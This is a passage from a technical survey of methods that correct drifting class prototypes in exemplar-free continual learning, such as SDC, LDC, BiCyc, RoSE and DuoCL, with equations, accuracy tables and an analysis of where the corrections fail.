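| Frozen after task 1 | 50.3% | – | 76.9% | – |

SDC improved the results in every row, but with plain fine-tuning it still did worse than the frozen network. To match the frozen network, it had to be combined with a training method that also limited the drift.

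Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared the corrections in a harder setting, training from scratch with only a tenth of the classes in the first task. They applied each correction to networks trained with LwF, so differences in final accuracy come from the correction.

| Dataset, ten tasks | No correction | SDC | LDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.5% | 40.6% | 45.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 28.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
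| ImageNet100 | 44.0% | 42.6% | 51.4% |

SDC gave almost no improvement here, while LDC gained 5 to 7 points. LDC also placed the prototypes more accurately. The error is one minus the cosine between the corrected prototype and the oracle mean. SDC's errors centred on about 0.1 after the second task and then spread further, while LDC's stayed mostly between 0 and 0.05 to the end.

LDC takes extra time because it has to train the map after every task. Xu and Krawczyk's *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal* reports about 200 seconds per CIFAR-100 task for LwF and more than 260 for LDC, while SDC and ADC added 5% or less.

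LDC needs no labels to fit its map, so it can also use unlabelled images. With labels for 5% of the CIFAR-100 images and features learned by CaSSLe, it raised accuracy from 23.2% to 32.8%, compared with 25.8% for SDC. But a good map can't correct a poor initial prototype. With 0.8% of the labels, or four images per class, and features from a different label-free method, LDC lowered accuracy from 20.5% to 18.6%.

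#### What stored images would add

With stored old images, the class means could be recomputed directly instead of estimated. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared the two approaches. LDC performed as well as means recomputed from about 20 images per class on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and slightly worse on ImageNet100.

Stored images also allow prototypes to follow the features during a task instead of jumping at its end. In *Continual Prototype Evolution*, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2020) mix replayed images into every batch and update the prototype of each class that appears in it:

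$$m_c\leftarrow\alpha\,m_c+(1-\alpha)\,\bar z_c,$$

where $\bar z_c$ is the mean of the class's features in that batch. They then rescale the prototype to length one. A value of $\alpha$ close to 1 worked best, since a few images give a noisy mean. The cost is a lag. With $\alpha=0.99$, a prototype needs about 69 updates to cover half the distance to a class that has suddenly moved.

### Fitting the map in both directions

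The methods above train the network first and estimate the movement afterwards. Xu and Krawczyk's method in *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (BiCyc, 2026) learns two maps while the network is still training on the new task. $A$ takes old features to new ones and will later move the prototypes. $D$ takes new features back to old ones. The first loss aligns both:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bi}}=\|D(z^t)-z^{t-1}\|^2+\|A(z^{t-1})-\text{sg}(z^t)\|^2.$$

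The notation $\text{sg}$ means that training treats the quantity as a constant. The first term therefore restrains the network, whose new features must still allow $D$ to rebuild the old ones, while the second term changes only $A$. Accuracy dropped sharply when the second term could also change the network.

A second loss asks each map to undo the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}=\|A(D(z^t))-\text{sg}(z^t)\|^2+\|D(A(z^{t-1}))-\text{sg}(z^{t-1})\|^2.$$

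The cycle loss counteracts the tendency of an ordinary least-squares map to shrink prototypes. Suppose an old feature is the sum of two unrelated signals of equal variance, and the new network keeps only one of them. The best prediction of the new feature is then half the old one. But the dropped signal may average to zero within a class. If so, a class with a mean of 2 on the old feature also has a mean of 2 on the new one, and the map wrongly moves its prototype to 1. The best map from new to old multiplies by 1, so a round trip halves every value, which the cycle loss penalises. With the paper's default weights on the two losses, the best forward multiplier in this example rises from 0.5 to about 0.61, so the cycle loss removes only part of the error.

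Xu and Krawczyk prove a general version. When the features are rescaled to be uncorrelated with equal variance, the cycle error equals the squared distance between the round-trip map and the identity. Reducing it pushes all the stretching factors of the round trip towards 1, so no direction shrinks to nothing. The guarantee covers only the region that the new images occupy. Any two maps that undo each other have zero cycle error, including two identity maps, so the alignment loss has to make the maps correct.

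On ten-task CIFAR-100, the starting system, AdaGauss, reached 46.8% accuracy. The cycle loss alone raised this to 47.8%, the alignment loss alone to 49.4%, and both together to 50.6%. These gains depend on the settings, as doubling the weight on the alignment loss cut accuracy to 47.2%.

In Xu and Krawczyk's measurements after the last task, BiCyc's prototypes were on average closer to the oracle means than those of LDC and AdaGauss, and fewer were far off. Part of this advantage may come from BiCyc's network rather than its map, because the loss on $D$ restrains drift, which leaves less to correct, and the distances aren't scaled by how spread out each network's features are.

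Tests of BiCyc also seem to contradict LDC's on whether a linear map works better than a two-layer network. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found the linear map better (45.4% against 43.7%), whereas replacing BiCyc's two-layer networks with linear maps lost 3.5 points. But the maps differ in size because the two systems use different numbers of features. A linear map between LDC's 512 features has 262,144 weights. BiCyc compresses the features to 64, so a linear map has only 4,096 weights, while its two-layer network has 264,256. The two results may therefore agree on how large a map ten classes of data can support.

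#### Where the methods stood in 2026

The table gives final accuracies from Xu and Krawczyk. DPCR (2025) estimates the shift between tasks, applies it to stored class statistics, and uses the corrected statistics to rebuild the classifier by ridge regression. The network for CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, was pre-trained, and the networks for the other datasets were trained from scratch.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | CUB-200, 10 tasks | CUB-200, 20 tasks |
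|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDC | 40.6% | 32.3% | 29.5% | 26.3% | 50.3% | 27.9% |
| EFC | 43.5% | 32.4% | 34.5% | 28.4% | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| ADC | 46.5% | 35.1% | 32.3% | 18.1% | 49.5% | 35.4% |
| LDC | 45.4% | 35.5% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 47.5% | 27.2% |
| AdaGauss | 46.8% | 37.9% | 32.9% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 45.0% |
| DPCR | 50.2% | 39.8% | 34.3% | 25.6% | – | – |
| BiCyc | 50.6% | 41.5% | 35.4% | 30.2% | 53.7% | 43.7% |

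The systems in the table differ in their training losses as well as their corrections, so the table doesn't rank the corrections themselves. BiCyc's lead over DPCR on ten-task CIFAR-100 is smaller than the variation between runs. EFC leads on 20-task CUB-200, although its correction is only a weighted average.

### Borrowing old classes from the test images

The new task's images represent the old classes poorly, but images of the old classes appear again when people use the system. In *Restoring Forgotten Knowledge in Non-Exemplar Class Incremental Learning through Test-Time Semantic Evolution*, Lu, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduce RoSE, which fits the map on the images that arrive for classification. It needs only the old and new feature extractors, with no labels for these images.

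1. Before testing, it fills a queue with artificial old features, made by adding a little noise to the stored means, and pairs them with their positions under a map learned during training.
2. Each test image passes through both feature extractors, and its two feature vectors replace the oldest pair in the queue.
3. With the old features as the rows of $Q_{\text{old}}$ and the new ones as the rows of $Q_{\text{new}}$, it computes the best linear map in one step: $W=(Q_{\text{old}}^\top Q_{\text{old}})^{-1}Q_{\text{old}}^\top Q_{\text{new}}$.
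4. It moves the stored means with this map and assigns the image to the class whose mean is closest in angle.

The one-step solution matters early on, because with fewer than ten test images per class, fitting the map by gradient descent gave lower accuracy than using no test images.

On ten-task CIFAR-100, RoSE reached 53.5%, compared with 45.5% for LDC and 46.5% for ADC. On ImageNet100, it reached 63.2%, compared with 50.9% for LDC and 47.6% for ADC. RoSE also trains the network with an extra contrastive loss, so not all of the gain comes from the test images.

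Lu and colleagues tested the drift estimates more directly by measuring the cosine between each old prototype's estimated drift vector and its real one. On CIFAR-100, the cosines were around 0.35 for SDC and 0.7 for ADC and LDC, while almost all of RoSE's were above 0.95. A cosine of 0.7 means the estimate points about 45 degrees away from the true movement. This is compatible with the small errors that Gomez-Villa and colleagues report for LDC, because they compared the prototypes' positions, not their movements. When a prototype is far from the origin, its estimated position can point almost the same way as its true position even if the estimated drift is in quite the wrong direction.

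RoSE and LDC both fit a linear map and differ mainly in the images they fit it on. The result is therefore good evidence that a linear map can describe the drift well, and that new classes alone are not enough to determine the map.

RoSE solves an easier problem, however, because it sees images of the old classes, and in the tests it fits the map on the same images it classifies. It must also keep running the old feature extractor, which raised the time per image from 0.0076 to 0.0136 seconds. Old classes that never return benefit less. When Lu and colleagues tested with images from only half the classes, accuracy on those classes rose from 49.1% to 50.5%, and accuracy on the other half fell from 56.8% to 54.4%.

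### Correcting a classifier during a stream

The same idea can correct the weight vectors of a head, provided that the system can compute them from stored sums. *DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) is a method for data that arrive in a continuous stream, too fast to train the whole network on every image. It keeps two matrices:

$$G=\sum_i z_i z_i^\top,\qquad C=\sum_i z_i y_i^\top,$$

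where $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the image's class and 0 elsewhere. Each column of $C$ is the sum of one class's features, so it holds that class's mean times its number of images. The head's weight vectors are the columns of $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}C$, where the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the solution stable. Updating the two sums is cheap, so every image contributes.

DuoCL also trains the feature extractor now and then on a small sample of recent images, which makes both sums out of date. It then fits a linear map $P$ from old to new features on that sample. If every past feature vector had moved from $z$ to $Pz$, the correct sums would be exactly

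$$G\leftarrow P\,G\,P^\top,\qquad C\leftarrow P\,C.$$

Since the sample is small, the fit includes a penalty on the distance between $P$ and the identity. $P$ then leaves directions that the sample doesn't cover unchanged.

Arockiaraj and colleagues compared DuoCL with the same classifier on a frozen network, using two large pre-trained vision transformers. On CIFAR-100, DuoCL raised final accuracy from 85.6% to 87.8% in class-incremental learning, and from 81.7% to 86.6% when classes could reappear in later tasks. On ImageNet-S, a set of sketches, it lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 58.0% with the larger transformer. Updating the network and correcting the sums therefore usually beat freezing the network, but it's unclear how much the correction itself contributes, because the paper's ablation varies the training losses and leaves the correction in place.

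### Where the corrections fail

#### New images in the wrong region

A map is reliable only in directions along which the new images vary. Suppose the system in the rotation example had seen only the image that moved from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Any linear map that sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) fits this image perfectly, whatever the map does to (0, 1). A prototype at (0, 1) should move to (−1, 0), but the image doesn't determine that. DuoCL's penalty would leave the prototype at (0, 1), which is no better than the naive prototype. SDC's weighted average would shift the prototype by the same vector as the image, however far apart the two are.

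Real feature spaces have hundreds of dimensions, but the data from a new task with five or ten classes may vary mainly along a few of them. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between LDC and the oracle means to this bias in the current data.

#### Errors that build up

Each correction starts from the result of the previous one. After ten tasks, a prototype from the first task has passed through nine estimated maps, and each later map also transforms the errors already made. If every map made the prototype 5% too short, its length would be 63% of the correct value after nine maps and 14% after 39.

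The oldest classes should therefore suffer most. Consistent with this, BiCyc's advantage over LDC on CIFAR-100 was 6 to 11 points on most old tasks and largest for the earliest ones.

Results on longer sequences support the same conclusion. In *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal*, Xu and Krawczyk split the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet into 10, 20 and 40 tasks. LDC's final accuracy fell from 34.2% to 24.9% and then 15.3%, while EFC's fell from 34.5% to 28.4% and then 21.5%. With 40 tasks, there are more maps, and they are worse because each task has only five classes. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. EFC also trains its head on artificial features of the old classes, which may be why it holds up better. Xu and Krawczyk's own method, which builds on EFC and places those features closer to the new classes, reached 23.2% with 40 tasks.

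#### Classes that have merged

Even a perfect correction only moves prototypes to the oracle means, which can't separate two old classes that have merged. A map fitted on new images may not reproduce the merger and would then keep the two prototypes apart although their images now overlap. The system can't detect this without old images. In the test by Gomez-Villa and colleagues, no movement of the prototypes could have closed the gap that remained between oracle and joint means.

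#### Large first tasks and pre-trained networks

A simpler alternative to correcting the prototypes is to freeze the feature extractor so that they never go out of date. FeCAM freezes the network after the first task and classifies by distance to each class mean, taking the class's covariance into account. Lu and colleagues compared FeCAM with the correction methods on CIFAR-100 in two setups, one with ten equal tasks and one with half the classes in the first task and the rest spread over ten small tasks.

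| Method | Ten equal tasks | Half the classes first |
|---|---|---|
| FeCAM (frozen network) | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| SDC | 41.4% | 34.4% |
| ADC | 46.5% | 44.1% |
| LDC | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| RoSE | 53.5% | 64.5% |

Every correction method beats the frozen network when the first task is small, because the frozen features are poor, but after a large first task the frozen network beats SDC, ADC and LDC by more than 17 points. Lu and colleagues attribute this to features drifting less after a large first task. That doesn't fit the results well, since prototypes that barely needed correcting would have kept these methods close to the frozen network. More likely, the features did move, and the five new classes per task gave too little information about how the first fifty had moved. RoSE also keeps training the network, but it fits its map on images of all the classes and does slightly better than freezing.

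With pre-trained networks, the gain from correcting prototypes varies. Their features usually drift less, so there is less to gain, and on ten-task CUB-200 BiCyc beat AdaGauss by only 0.8 points. But when Gomez-Villa and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer on ten tasks of car models, accuracy with uncorrected prototypes fell from 85.8% after the first task to 53.4% after the last. Final accuracy was 53.3% with SDC and 62.9% with LDC.
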